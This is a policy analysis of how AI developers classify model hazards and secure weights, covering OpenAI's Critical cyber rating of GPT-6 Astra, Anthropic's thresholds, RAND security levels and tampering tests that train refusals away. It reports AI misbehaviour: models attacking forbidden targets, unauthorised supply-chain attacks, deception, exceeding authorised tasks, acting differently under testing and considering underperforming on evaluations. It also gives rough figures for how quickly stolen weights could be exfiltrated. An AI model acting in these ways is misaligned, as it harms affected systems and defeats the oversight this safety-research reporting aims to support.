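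The second reason is that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its AI research threshold, but that it was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and had to rely on more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

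The second reason is more convincing than the first. A fixed list of safeguards isn't much use if it may be wrong and nobody can tell when it applies. The collective action argument depends on the world being safer if Anthropic keeps building powerful models than if it stops. That may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

Critics worry most about losing a clear stopping point. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME (*Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that he found the change understandable. But he worried that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He also took the rewrite as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with the models.

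The change resembles the WHO's move from fixed biosafety levels to risk assessment, and it has a similar weakness. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good safety argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it publishes Risk Reports and submits some of them to outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewer. This is more scrutiny than a laboratory's private risk assessment usually gets, though a reviewer can't stop a release.

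The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas a new version of the GHS takes two years. Some changes only clarified the wording, but version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so a model tested in April and one tested in June might not have been held to the same threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra: from suspicion to a tier

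OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far of a model moving through one of these schemes. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. All earlier OpenAI models had stayed at High or below.

On this suspicion alone, OpenAI moved testing of Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every use in which it acted as an agent. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new rules until it complied.

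OpenAI was already dealing with a related accident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

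The evidence on Astra came from several kinds of test, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and tests how far it can exploit them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it recalled from the following year.

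The company therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a test on software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke into one.

OpenAI also ran longer trials on a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and hardened against attack. Experts supervised Astra for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, again using previously unknown flaws.

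An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

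Whether these results meet the Critical threshold depends on how literally one reads it. The threshold requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes two, a browser and an operating system. Irregular's testers evidently defined a hardened target more strictly, or used harder targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the 1 September announcement that designated the model as Critical, paraphrases the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws in "many well-protected systems", which is easier to satisfy. Still, OpenAI regards any test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a company that waited for proof on "many" systems would first have to test a dangerous model against many targets. The designation seems reasonable, but another company with the same results could have stayed at High.

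### How the other areas came out

In biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High. The company uses four tests of whether a model can help with practical laboratory work, and Astra refused many of the questions. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
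|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests on the adjusted scores and two on the raw scores. The adjustment stops a developer from lowering a model's tier by training it to refuse. But it would also make a model look capable if it refused questions it couldn't have answered, so the adjusted score is better treated as an upper limit. Four more tests, for the Critical threshold, involved predictions such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra fell short on all four, although OpenAI describes those thresholds as preliminary.

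Astra remained below High for self-improvement, although it resolved 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) in a test drawn from OpenAI's research, more than Sol did. One model can therefore have three different tiers at once, much as methanol has separate categories for toxicity and flammability.

### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI had to guard against malicious people using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters also check conversations as they happen, and OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts that look risky. To guard against attacks Astra might start itself, OpenAI put a monitor on the model's reasoning and actions that can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may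 miss harmful behaviour or act too late.

Vetted security workers can apply for a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. Through this service, Astra completes 92% of requests to write a demonstration exploit for a flaw, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards. Its tier is the same in both cases because the tier describes what the model can do without safeguards. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the tier which service a customer has.

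OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, and two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later that month. It treated the smaller models as High in cybersecurity and biology, so they needed only the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6.

The rule about halting development never clearly came into force. On 7 August OpenAI hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough. In between, it delayed parts of the work and continued others under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before the designation. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It wrote on 18 August that it would do so, but seems not to have published a new version before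 the release.

The safeguards were not necessarily inadequate, and the slowdown was real and apparently expensive. But a rule that applies only after a company classifies its own model gives the company some control over when the rule applies. The company would have had less discretion if "cannot rule out Critical" had triggered the halt.

The most useful outside check came three months later, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through the network's security in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version, released in November. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

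*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) cautions that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

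These results bear on the second half of the Critical threshold, which concerns a model's ability to carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. They partly support the rating, because the test separated the models rated Critical from the one rated High. A real company with staff on watch would be harder to break into, so the test doesn't show how often Astra would succeed in practice. But turning off the safeguards was the right choice, because a tier is supposed to measure hazard.

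### Crossing a line without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 standards as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

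In one of the trials behind the decision, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. The result was worrying, but the margin of error was wide, about 13 percentage points either way for each group. The smaller Sonnet 4, which raised the score to 42%, stayed at ASL-2.

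Chemical regulators use a similar approach when they move a mixture into a more severe category because data are missing. This approach works well if the safeguards are affordable and the possible harm is very large. Anthropic could release Opus 4 on the same day with stronger filters, so being wrong would mean some added expense and some unnecessary refusals. A precaution that kept the model off the market for a year would have been much harder to adopt on the same evidence.

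The timing also shows a weakness of letting one company write both the thresholds and the safeguards. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic describes the revision as minor, and perhaps it was, but a laboratory can't change the BSL-3 requirements just before its own inspection.

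In November 2026 Anthropic crossed a different threshold, the one for AI research, because of what it expected to happen. Under its policy, this threshold is crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause.

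Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the effort may not produce twice the progress.

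In an amended filing with US securities regulators on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because of AI's help with research. This estimate gives the decision some support, but well-specified tasks are only part of the "aggregate capabilities" in the policy.

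Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that waited until it had observed the acceleration might get them too late. They include comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and research into defending against the world's best-equipped attackers. But a threshold of this kind classifies a company's rate of progress rather than a model, so the result can't be used to label a particular set of weights.

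### What the tiers leave out

A capability test shows what a model can do when somebody tries hard to elicit the behaviour, but not its propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for or authorised the behaviour. Chemicals don't need a separate assessment of this kind because they don't act to release themselves from their containers. An AI agent with access to tools might do something comparable.

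OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra in its Critical tier and GPT-5.6 Sol in the lower High tier, but Astra misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting but forbidden target outside the assignment. OpenAI found that Sol went after that target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

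On 28 September, however, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI had already warned that the absence of failures in its own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can stay within one limit and break another, but they make it difficult to give a model a single grade for good behaviour. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

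How a model tends to behave can matter more than its capability tier. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Neither account suggests that it had reached a higher capability threshold than the Astra already on sale. A customer or regulator who looked only at the tiers would have had no reason to expect OpenAI to release one and hold back the other.

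The developers' frameworks mostly deal with this problem outside the tier. OpenAI lists good behaviour among the possible safeguards, so a company can argue that a Critical model is safe partly because it reliably follows instructions and shows few signs of deception. The framework treats the tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for further research and sets no High or Critical level for it. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but models meet it because of their access, the trust placed in them and their ability to commit sabotage. Evidence that they are unlikely to commit sabotage comes later, in the argument that the risk is low.

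Developers have good reason to keep behaviour out of a model's tier, because fine-tuning can cheaply change behaviour, whereas the underlying abilities are harder to remove. A tier that fell whenever a model behaved well would be out of date as soon as somebody retrained the model. The drawback is that the tier doesn't reflect behaviour, which is what kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

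## What handling rules can be attached to model weights?

Most safeguards that follow from a developer's tiers, such as filters, user vetting and monitoring, run on the developer's own servers, so someone who steals the weights gets the model without them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, found that the thief would then need only the architecture and computing power to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret and may be possible to infer from the weights file. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens at the time, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

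### A model file from checkpoint to deletion

Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each full copy takes up 4 terabytes.

The first copies of a model's weights are checkpoints saved during training, and a late one may be worth stealing before training has finished. A rule for this stage could require the developer to encrypt every checkpoint, record where it is, and protect it according to the highest tier the finished model might plausibly reach, since nobody has tested the model yet. OpenAI did something similar when it strengthened the protection of GPT-6 Astra's weights while it only suspected that the model was Critical.

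Encryption protects stored weights only as well as the keys are protected. RAND recommends holding the keys in a dedicated management system, keeping weights on servers rather than staff laptops, and tracking every copy on the network. An attacker can steal a forgotten copy from a poorly protected machine even if every other copy is well secured.

Researchers inside the company need to use the model but rarely need the file that holds its weights. An interface that answers queries without letting anyone copy the weights allows many people to use the model while few have access to the file. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit that access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A second authorised person would have to approve the riskiest actions, such as moving the file, and the system would log the request and both names. The log also needs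 protection, because a thief with enough access could edit it.

A developer that sends the model to a cloud provider gives up direct control of the building, the machines and some of the staff. A transfer record could state which version went where, who approved it, how many copies the provider may make and when it must delete them. A transfer abroad may also need an export licence. Encryption protects the file in transit, but the provider's machines have to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this weakness by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although it wasn't ready for routine use in mid-2024.

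Once the model is in public use, the developer can't disconnect the machines, but it can cap how fast data leaves them. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying the 4-terabyte file would take 4 × 10¹² / 10⁵ = 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 15 months. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would still need nearly four months. The same cap allows about 17,000 words of text per second, which is ample for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some considered incredibly useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

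Fine-tuning or compressing a model produces a new model with most of the original's abilities. A handling rule could require a record of the original and of what changed, and keep the original's restrictions in place until somebody has tested the new model. Whether the new model should also inherit the original's hazard class is a separate question.

Deletion is the hardest stage to verify. After sterilising a culture, a laboratory can check that nothing grows. When a company overwrites a file of weights, or destroys the only key that decrypts it, a witness can sign a record, but the record covers only that known copy. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so the reliability of a deletion certificate depends on the logs of every earlier stage.

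### RAND's five security levels

How strictly a developer should apply these duties depends on who might try to steal the file. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND defined five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
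|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state-backed groups | isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
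| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware |

SL4 differs from SL3 largely in how far a developer can trust software. State-backed groups may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so at SL4 the developer has to build the critical limits into hardware. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security instead of two. SL5 calls for eight layers, and its rules would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Hardware and software may come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier.

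The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which are close to ordinary good practice, but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance standard. A law that simply required "SL4" would therefore turn contested advice into a legal test, as has happened with the US biosafety manual.

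RAND's levels also don't specify which models need which protection. A hazard classification would have to match each model to a level, as biosafety specialists do when they choose a laboratory for an organism. Anthropic suggests a way to do this for the whole industry. Models that reach its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons would need precautions against opportunistic theft, and those that reach its thresholds for new weapons or automated research would probably need security close to SL4.

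### How close are developers to SL4 and SL5?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND researcher Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach it, partly because AI models will make poorly funded attackers more capable.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed plan. It is a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. The draft aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a developer to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. SL5 is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

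The design centres on a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that hold the weights and run everything needing direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and engineers can't experiment interactively. Hardware caps the amount of data going out, and larger transfers leave on encrypted physical media. A wider research network surrounds the enclave and also has no connection to the outside world. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times.

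Several parts of the plan depend on things that don't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks on the chip. Companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. Training one model across several sites may become impractical if large data transfers have to be made on physical drives.

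The design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. It doesn't solve the problem of securing a model that has to answer the public, and RAND likewise made an exception for production use when it called for complete isolation. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project of the US standards agency NIST, has a wider scope and will adapt existing federal security controls to several kinds of AI system and to components such as weights.

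Developers report more modest protections today. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders, while RAND makes insiders a central concern of SL3, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of SL3 here. Anthropic argues that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable judgement about likelihood, but a single thief could post the file online and give everyone an unguarded copy. A developer can also block a jailbreak after discovering it, but can't block the use of a stolen file.

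OpenAI lists the measures protecting Astra but doesn't assign them a RAND level. It encrypted checkpoints, tightened access, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the permanent access rights of employees and programs. It also separated its networks so that one compromised program wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet. Other controls restrict outgoing data and monitor specifically for attempts to extract weights. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment when moving paused work into the new environments.

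These measures resemble items on RAND's lists, but an outsider can't work out a security level from them without knowing, for example, how many people can reach the weights. The measures are also meant to keep Astra from breaking out. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a form of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specifically for it yet. A network that is secure against human thieves may still be weak against a model that is very capable at hacking and that the company runs inside the network.

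### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developers choose the measures. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, and protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

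OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules, lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. These duties are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them. But meeting the legal minimum may not be enough. METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

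### A safety data sheet for a model

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model that describes how they tested it and what safeguards they added. The card is the nearest equivalent to a chemical safety data sheet. The comparison below uses the card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Data sheet sections | Equivalent for a model file | What Astra's card provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: identity, hazards, ingredients | version, digital fingerprint, parent model, tiers, training data | name, tiers, a general description of the data |
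| 4–6: first aid, fire, spills | what to do after a theft, leak or new jailbreak | OpenAI's own response to jailbreaks |
| 7–8: handling, storage, protection | security level, access rules, required filters | a summary of OpenAI's own controls |
| 9–12: properties and effects | test results, with the tools and safeguards used | detailed results |
| 13–16: disposal, transport, regulation, other | deletion, transfer and export rules, revision history | revision history |

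The digital fingerprint would be a short code calculated from the file, and the code would change if anyone altered a single weight. A recipient could use it to check that the sheet belongs to the file they have.

The card covers hazards in detail but handling only briefly because OpenAI wrote it mainly for people who will use Astra over the internet and never hold the weights. A chemical supplier, by contrast, writes a data sheet for someone about to receive the chemical. The limited handling guidance matters more to a cloud provider, or to a company that runs someone else's model on its own machines. Outside testers have a similar need, and OpenAI promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. Those recommendations are probably the closest thing to a handling section at present.

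Anthropic's Risk Reports provide some of the missing information, since they have to describe security measures and discuss how well those measures work. However, the reports come out every three to six months and cover all the company's public models together, so they wouldn't be attached to a particular weights file.

A model's data sheet would also raise a confidentiality problem, because a full account of how a company guards its weights might help someone steal them. Telling a warehouse to keep acid away from metal carries no such risk. OpenAI's public card already omits details that could help attackers, which the company keeps in an internal report. A standard sheet would probably need a public part and a restricted part for recipients.

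It would also need frequent updates. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September 2026, the month of its release. The changes included new sections on two smaller models and corrected health scores, after the company found it had set up the original tests wrongly.

### Where physical containment stops being a guide

Laboratory containment works partly because dangerous materials are hard to reproduce. Growing a pathogen takes skill, equipment and time, and the culture may mutate or die. Model weights lack this protection because a single command can make an identical copy of the file.

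Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of a drum of acid, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and a stock check finds nothing missing. The developer has to detect the act of copying, through logs or unusual network traffic, and RAND warns that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

Limits on outgoing data can work against the theft of model weights because weight files are large and a small fraction of one is of little use. No comparable limit would work for a laboratory's microbes, because they multiply and a smear on a glove may be enough for a thief.

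After a leak, though, the advantage is gone. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Deliberate publication has the same effect, because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when everybody can download it. A stricter class assigned later can't impose storage rules on people who already have the file, so any handling rule for open release has to take effect before publication.

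The main reply is that someone who has a model may still be unable to run it. The 4-terabyte model would need at least 20 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. Governments can restrict chip sales, cloud providers can check large customers, and hosting companies can refuse to run a particular model. Khawam uses similar reasoning to argue for export controls on open-weight models.

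This reply is partly right, but the barrier is lower than it looks. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the minimum to five chips, and a provider would struggle to pick out one customer renting five chips among thousands of ordinary customers. States and large criminal groups may have their own hardware. Controls on computing therefore limit the scale of misuse better than they prevent it. A provider might notice the large amount of hardware needed to run thousands of hacking agents around the clock, but getting one set of instructions for making a pathogen takes very little hardware. At the price RAND estimated in 2024, a million tokens would cost less than $5.

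## Can a model file have a hazard category of its own?

A rule that matches each model to a security level assumes that the weights file has some degree of hazard to match. There is a serious argument that it has none:

1. A hazard category records a property that belongs to the thing itself and that different laboratories can measure with similar results.
2. What a model can do depends on its tools, its prompts, any further training, its safeguards and who is using it.
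3. If a property changes with the circumstances, it doesn't belong to the thing itself.
4. Model weights therefore have no hazard category of their own.

### Does dependence on context rule out a category?

A model's abilities vary with its surroundings. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), software that lets a model plan and use outside tools can make it more capable than the bare model, and can even get help that the bare model would refuse. The user and the task matter too. In one randomised study the paper cites, of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Safeguards are the least stable part because, as the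 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, anyone who holds the weights can remove them fairly easily.

A property can belong to a thing itself even if it changes with the circumstances. Sugar is soluble even in a dry bowl. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that an object has now because of what it would do under certain conditions. Most chemical hazards are dispositions too. Petrol doesn't burn without oxygen, and its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite, changes with air pressure. Chemists still classify the liquid, after correcting the measured flash point to standard pressure.

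When a hazard depends too much on conditions for one label, the people who classify it change what they label. Aluminium powder has its own classification because it can catch fire easily, unlike an aluminium saucepan. Hydrogen peroxide's category depends on its concentration, since it is a household antiseptic at 3% and a strong oxidiser at 70%. Biosafety specialists go further and assign levels to procedures. A hazard that depends on context can therefore still be classified, though the classification may need to apply to a different unit.

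Models are still harder to classify than chemicals. A substance's concentration is a single number, and it has a handful of common forms, but there is no obvious limit to the tools, prompts and training that somebody might add to a model. An engine may be a closer comparison. Engineers can measure its power output on a test bench under standard conditions, even though the top speed it produces depends on the car. Model weights could have a hazard category in the same sense if somebody can develop a comparable standard test.

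### Measuring what the weights make possible

The most promising proposal is to classify weights by what a competent attacker could get from them after removing the safeguards and adding good tools. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend something close to this for open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A company that hosts its model can test the service as it intends to run it. Tse and colleagues argue that once the weights are public, testers have to consider the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible.

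The idea fits in a short formula:

U(w, B) = max S(a(w)), over every adaptation a that costs at most B

Here w is the weights file, and an adaptation is any combination of further training, prompting and tools. S is the adapted model's score on a dangerous task, and B is the attacker's budget. U is therefore the best score anyone could get from the file within that budget. A hazard category would be a range of U values, much as an oral toxicity category is a range of LD50 values.

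The formula needs a budget, B, because an attacker with unlimited money could overwrite every weight and train a new model from scratch. Every large file would then belong in the top category, whatever it originally contained. B therefore has to stay well below the cost of training a comparable model. The tools need a limit too, because if testers gave a weak model a finished hacking program that ran at the press of a button, the score would mostly reflect the program. A fair test would also run the same tools with a very weak model to see how much difference the weights make.

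It also has to specify an attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. It is reasonable to rate a file by what the stronger groups could do with it, even though there are few of them, because one professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

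The framework combines capability with the deployment environment, the likely attackers and society's ability to withstand harm. The same model can therefore be above the threshold for release in one society and below it in another. This is a sensible way to decide on a release, but it is an assessment of risk, whereas a hazard category for the file would use only capability.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the upper bound

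OpenAI tried a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

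The team started from a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers so that it gives more of them. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

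In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. On a test that required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, human experts scored about 20%, and the retrained version beat the experts. A label based on the release version would have been badly wrong. But the retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

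OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that it had already rated below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The team's other methods, including having the model choose between several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

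OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after this training, the model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI had an interest in that answer because it wanted to release the model. It also had better training methods than almost any attacker, so if its team couldn't get the model to High, a weaker team with the same budget probably couldn't either. The developer is therefore a good choice to run such a test, preferably with somebody else checking.

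The result doesn't rule out an attacker with a better idea. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic, and that they didn't put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound than ordinary tests do, but strictly speaking, such a test finds a minimum for U, because another team may score higher.

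A very capable model can also exceed the range of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 quotes METR, which ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it would have needed harder tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. Anthropic also noticed that a version of the model without safety training sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. The company doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but such behavior can also cause a test to understate a model's maximum ability.

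### How repeatable would the result be?

Repeatability is a more serious problem for the proposal than dependence on context. Two laboratories that run the same fixed test on the same file with the same tools should get similar scores. Some margins of error in the gpt-oss tests were several percentage points wide, which is tolerable. But if each laboratory can look for the best adaptation, the result also depends on its researchers' skill. A university team without OpenAI's training methods might get a much lower score from the same weights.

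The bound can also rise while the file stays the same, because attackers' tools and training methods improve. Chemists reclassify a substance when they get better data, but they don't expect its lethal dose to fall every year. A hazard category for weights would therefore need a date and a budget, for example "below High for a budget of $5 million, tested in August 2025". It should probably expire unless somebody repeats the test.

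A hazard category can still be meaningful when test results vary. Regulators use rat toxicity studies, even though their results often disagree, because the size of the error is roughly known. To get a comparable figure for AI models, several independent teams would have to test the same weights with the same budget and publish how far their results differ.

### Can a developer lower the bound by filtering the data?

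Training a model to refuse requests cannot lower its hazard category if testers remove the safeguards before they test it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might lower it, because an attacker would have to add the missing knowledge.

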